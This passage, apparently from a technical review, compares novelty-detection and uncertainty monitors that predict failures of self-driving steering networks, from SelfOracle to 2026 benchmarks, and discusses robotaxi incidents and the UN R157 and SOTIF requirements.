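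| Score | AUROC | Failures predicted | False alarms in altered conditions | False alarms in normal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.924 | 77% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Autoencoder with one hidden layer | 0.907 | 72% | 10.6% | 5.2% |
| Network that predicts the next frame | 0.915 | 10% | 0.7% | 0% |
| DeepRoad | 0.799 | 33% | 9.7% | 5.4% |

The variational autoencoder predicted 405 of 526 failures (77%). For this result, the paper's introduction gives a false alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions, but the results table gives 4.6%. Setting ε to 1% lowered the false alarm rate in normal conditions to 0.2% and the share of failures predicted to 56%.

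In ordinary driving, the monitor raised a false alarm in 4.6% of three-second windows, or about one a minute. In the altered conditions, it raised 405 correct alarms and 1,027 false ones, so 72% of its alarms were false.

The next-frame predictor separated dangerous windows from safe ones about as well as the variational autoencoder, but it missed nine in ten failures because its threshold was too high. A designer with only normal recordings would have seen no false alarms, and so no sign of the problem.

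SelfOracle's predictions remained nearly as good when the researchers required about six seconds' warning. This surprised the researchers, who caution that the gradually worsening weather may partly explain it. If heavy rain lasts for many seconds and eventually causes a crash, an alarm six seconds earlier may show only that it was raining. Pomerleau's test had a similar weakness because it included only one change of road.

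In their poster *Predicting Safety-Critical Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems Using Autoencoders*, Stocco, Weiss and colleagues report that the autoencoders took about 3 milliseconds per prediction, compared with about 45 for DeepRoad. Three milliseconds is fast enough for a car, but the researchers tested the detectors on recordings, so the alarms could not slow the car or prevent a crash.

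### Faults in the network instead of the weather

SelfOracle uses only the camera image and doesn't examine the steering network. The same designers' next monitor, *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022), uses attention maps, which highlight the parts of the image that influence the steering. It raises an alarm when a map is unusual, an idea close to Chen and colleagues' use of saliency maps. ThirdEye predicted 98% of failures up to three seconds ahead.

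Some of the same researchers then tested monitors based on model uncertainty. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared ensembles and dropout with both earlier monitors on 265 failures. Some failures came from severe changes in weather and light, and others from milder rain, fog or snow. The rest happened in sunshine, when the researchers deliberately used badly trained steering networks.

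The table gives the share of failures each method predicted, averaged over warning times of one, two and three seconds. The last column gives the share of alarms that were correct, averaged over the three kinds of test.

| Method | Severe conditions | Milder weather | Faulty network | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 10 networks | 100% | 92% | 95% | 79% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 100% | 90% | 93% | 96% |
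| Dropout, 32 passes | 96% | 83% | 95% | 37% |
| SelfOracle | 95% | 84% | 57% | 60% |
| ThirdEye | 94% | 75% | 95% | 24% |

SelfOracle predicted failures in severe conditions nearly as well as the ensembles but did much worse when the fault was in the network. This makes sense, because an autoencoder has nothing to detect on a sunny road that resembles the training images. SelfOracle caught 41% of the failures caused by network faults three seconds ahead and 82% one second ahead, probably because the view became unusual only once the car had started to leave the road.

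The ensembles' success with faulty networks isn't evidence that a faulty network can estimate its own uncertainty. Grewal and colleagues used recordings from the earlier ThirdEye work, so the ensembles scored images from drives that other networks had steered. The ensembles contained only networks that could drive several laps without a failure, so their disagreement couldn't have come from the fault itself. It probably came from the odd positions the faulty network had steered the car into, which would still be useful in a monitor.

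The researchers also chose each method's configuration and threshold by how well they predicted the recorded failures. A designer without recorded failures couldn't do this, so all the figures may be somewhat optimistic.

Computing time was less of a problem than for Kahn and colleagues' drone. An ensemble of five small networks took 2.5 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor and an ensemble of 50 took 17.7, compared with 12.8 for SelfOracle. ThirdEye was more than 100 times slower than the ensembles. However, these steering networks are tiny by current standards, and running even five copies of a model with billions of weights would take far longer.

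### Monitors built into the driving network

Another approach is to build novelty detection into the network that drives. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Autoencoder for End-to-End Control of Autonomous Driving with Novelty Detection*, trained a variational autoencoder on data from a full-scale autonomous vehicle. The network can also learn to output a steering command directly, so it uses the same compressed code for steering and novelty detection, as Pomerleau's much smaller network did.

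The codes also show which situations are rare in the training data. Amini and colleagues used this information to correct for the imbalance and speed up training, which needed only a fraction of the full dataset. This use of novelty detection doesn't depend on the car raising a correct alarm on the road. A rough measure of rarity is enough for choosing training images, since a mistake wastes some computing time but doesn't cause a crash.

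*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020), by Filos and colleagues, uses uncertainty to choose a safer plan. Several networks learn from an expert driver, and each one estimates how likely the expert would be to follow a given plan. The cautious version judges each plan by its lowest estimate. Suppose three networks give these log-probabilities, where higher is better:

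| Plan | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake | −1 | −1 | −6 | −2.7 | −6 |
| Follow | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

A planner that averaged the networks' ratings would overtake, while the cautious planner would follow because one network rates overtaking very poorly. If the networks' ratings differ too much for every plan, the car can query the expert and learn from the answer.

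The researchers also built a set of tests called CARNOVEL, in which cars trained in one simulated town face unusual turns, busy streets, hills and roundabouts. Unlike SelfOracle's weather changes, these situations may require a car to do something it has never done before, even in clear weather.

The cautious rule can't help when all the networks make the same mistake. It also depends on having a safe plan among the possible plans, or an expert available when none is safe.

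### Tests on newer driving systems

SelfOracle has become a standard comparison for newer monitors, and it does much worse in their tests than in its own.

*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) tested novelty detection in a simulator on Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. The scenery was ordinary, and the danger came from other vehicles that cut in on a highway or crossed an intersection. A frame counted as dangerous if a collision followed within three seconds.

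With the false alarm rate set to 5% of frames, SelfOracle flagged 31% of the dangerous frames on the highway and 53% at the intersection. The researchers' own monitor flagged 47% and 76%. It uses the positions of detected vehicles, their predicted paths, the car's plan and its control commands, and learns from recorded collisions. When three flagged frames in a row triggered an alarm, SelfOracle's average warning time was 1.1 seconds on the highway and 1.7 seconds at the intersection, compared with 2.3 and 2.5 seconds for the other monitor.

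SelfOracle flagged at least one frame before 97% of the highway collisions, while the researchers' monitor did so before 81%. This measure is easy to score well on because each collision had about 59 dangerous frames before it. A program that flagged 5% of frames at random would flag at least one of those 59 about 95% of the time. When the researchers required ten flagged frames in a row, SelfOracle's result fell to 12% and their own monitor's to 35%.

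The other monitor's advantage depends on having collisions in its training data, 33 on highways and 110 at intersections. Its designers could also simulate more collisions of the same types. Such training is good preparation for known dangers, but it gives less reason for confidence about dangers nobody has simulated.

Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, studied Alpamayo 1.5, an NVIDIA driving model with ten billion weights that writes a short explanation before it plans the next 6.4 seconds of driving. The main test used 100 plans whose explanations human judges had found reliable. The judges rated nine of these plans unsafe. A second set contained 15 unsafe plans from scenes the researchers had chosen as hazardous or unusual.

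The researchers' own monitor checks whether the plan does what the explanation says, rather than measuring novelty. It uses a language model to compare the two, given the position of the lane.

| Monitor | Unsafe plans flagged, of 9 | Safe plans flagged, of 91 | Unsafe plans flagged in hazardous scenes, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle, simple autoencoder | 3 | 16 | 1 |
| SelfOracle, variational autoencoder | 0 | 3 | 2 |
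| Two-second following rule | 4 | 33 | 4 |
| Explanation check, using Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 18 | 7 |

The numbers are small, but the last column shows that SelfOracle did poorly. It flagged at most 2 of 15 unsafe plans, even in scenes that people had picked for being hazardous or unusual. The researchers had trained its autoencoders on 125,969 images from 630 other scenes, so a shortage of images is unlikely to be the main reason. More likely, the hazards took up too little of the picture or were unusual in meaning rather than appearance.

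The explanation check can also miss a dangerous plan if it matches a dangerous explanation. The researchers originally collected 150 explanations but left a third of them out of the comparison because they were unreliable.

Uncertainty scores can also fail on newer systems. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a simulated car with an uncertainty monitor that intervened only after warning on three updates in a row. When a pedestrian stood in the lane, the warning ended sooner than that, and the car hit the pedestrian. When animals crossed the road in another encounter, the monitor never triggered. The paper's own system stopped in both cases because it checks the planned path for danger without waiting for the driving network to become uncertain. Both examples were picked to illustrate a rival method, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

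### Unfamiliar objects on the highway

Unlike weather, which changes most of an image, an object in the road may change only a small part. Mosin, Staron and colleagues (2022), researchers at Volvo and Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, tested whether autoencoders could detect such objects in *Comparing autoencoder-based approaches for anomaly detection in highway driving scenario images*. They trained the autoencoders on pictures of empty roads and treated any vehicle as an anomaly. The vehicles stood in for unknown objects, since a real highway monitor that worked this way would raise an alarm at every passing car.

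The researchers tried two novelty scores. One was the reconstruction error, and the other measured how unusual the autoencoder's code was.

| Test images | AUROC, reconstruction error | AUROC, code |
|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator, original colours | 0.976 | 0.954 |
| Simple simulator, greyscale | 0.727 | 0.871 |
| Real roads | 0.613 | 0.471 |

Much of the high score in the top row came from colour, because many of the simulated vehicles were bright yellow and stood out against the grey road. When the researchers repainted one yellow car grey, its novelty score fell from 0.246 to 0.101. A safety monitor that relied on this score would detect a yellow car much more easily than a grey one, even though both are obstacles.

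The result on real roads is close to chance, but the autoencoder was trained on only 266 images. The edges of trees also produced large reconstruction errors, which could hide the error produced by a vehicle. Blur can hide a traffic cone in a similar way.

The design of the autoencoder mattered even more than colour. In a more realistic simulator, the best version used skip connections, which pass detail directly from the encoder to the decoder, and had an AUROC of 0.993. An otherwise identical version without them had an AUROC of about 0.33, so it usually gave empty roads a higher novelty score than roads with vehicles. This may be surprising, since skip connections could make it easier to copy an unfamiliar object.

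The results were equally sensitive to the choice of threshold. In the simple simulator, thresholding the reconstruction error detected 30 of the 31 images with vehicles (97%) at a false alarm rate of 5%. Detecting the remaining image required a threshold so low that it also flagged 61% of the empty roads.

### Marking the unknown object

Out-of-distribution segmentation gives each pixel its own novelty score and so maps the unfamiliar areas of an image, which a single score for the whole image cannot do. The car can then steer around a tyre lying in the road, or ignore a strange object on the pavement, without handing over control.

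Most methods start from a segmentation network. If none of its known classes fits a group of pixels well, the group may belong to an unknown object. This avoids the averaging problem, because a small object can get a high novelty score even when the rest of the scene is ordinary.

A modern image has so many pixels that even a detector with a low false alarm rate flags many of them wrongly. If an unknown object covers 2,000 pixels of a two-million-pixel image, a detector that flags 95% of the object's pixels and 1% of all the others will mark 1,900 pixels correctly and about 20,000 wrongly. The car must therefore group the flagged pixels into objects and discard the stray ones, which risks discarding a small or distant obstacle too.

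In *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025) review the field with a focus on road obstacles. They compare existing methods on two widely used benchmarks, the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan and LostAndFound-NoKnown. They also examine how well the methods would suit real vehicles and discuss the remaining challenges. Both benchmarks measure how well a method marks objects in still images, so a good result doesn't show that a car would detect an object early enough to brake or correctly determine whether it could safely drive over it.

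Novelty scores for individual pixels and for the whole image suit different dangers. If thick smoke or a dirty lens affects the entire picture, a map of unfamiliar pixels can't show the car a way around it, and the car needs to detect that its camera is no longer reliable.

### Robotaxi incidents in 2026

In 2026, robotaxis from two companies drove into unusual scenes on public roads. Zoox, which Amazon owns, issued a recall after one of its cars entered a smoke-filled fire scene. On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several of them had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. By the end of the month,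 it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

Smoke should be fairly easy for a novelty detector to flag because it changes much of the image, but it may lower the novelty score instead, as mist and fog sometimes do. The Zoox incident doesn't show whether the car failed to recognise the smoke as unusual, or recognised it and wrongly decided that it could continue.

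The construction closure is harder to recognize as unfamiliar. A car that has driven millions of miles has passed plenty of traffic cones, barriers and police cars, but together they mean the road is closed. A novelty score based on appearance could easily stay low, as it did for many of the traffic-light trucks in Elhafsi and colleagues' simulations. The car that tried to get around the patrol cars may have detected them correctly and treated them as ordinary obstacles.

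Companies seldom disclose how their cars detect unusual scenes, so neither incident is evidence for or against a particular novelty score. Both show that a whole driving system, with several kinds of sensor and people available to help, can still enter an area that most human drivers would recognise as closed to them.

Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, according to the company's own analysis, which Fortune also reports. This is far more evidence about actual driving than any simulator test provides, but it is weak evidence about rare scenes. If one mile in 100,000 passed through a very strange scene, and the cars had injury crashes there at a thousand times the average human rate, those crashes would lower the overall reduction only from 83% to 82%.

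The figure also measures the entire system, so it doesn't show how much of the reduction, if any, comes from recognising unfamiliar scenes. Careful driving in ordinary traffic could account for nearly all of it.

### What rules and standards require

Vehicle rules generally require a result and leave the method to the manufacturer. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else. An active system must recognise every situation in which it needs to hand control back to the driver, and the manufacturer must declare the types of situation. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must perform a manoeuvre to minimise risk, such as slowing to a stop.

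This in effect requires the system to detect the limits of its design conditions. A manufacturer can meet much of this requirement with a map, a rain sensor and a check on whether the lane markings are visible, without a general novelty detector. A declared list also can't include situations that nobody foresaw.

The ISO 21448 standard, known as SOTIF, deals with dangers that arise when a system has no broken parts but can't cope with its surroundings. Grewal and colleagues point out that it covers both unknown conditions outside the car and uncertain behaviour inside the system, which correspond roughly to the bad weather and the badly trained networks in their tests. SelfOracle predicted most of the failures caused by bad weather but little more than half of those caused by badly trained networks, so a manufacturer that relied on reconstruction error alone would miss many of the latter.
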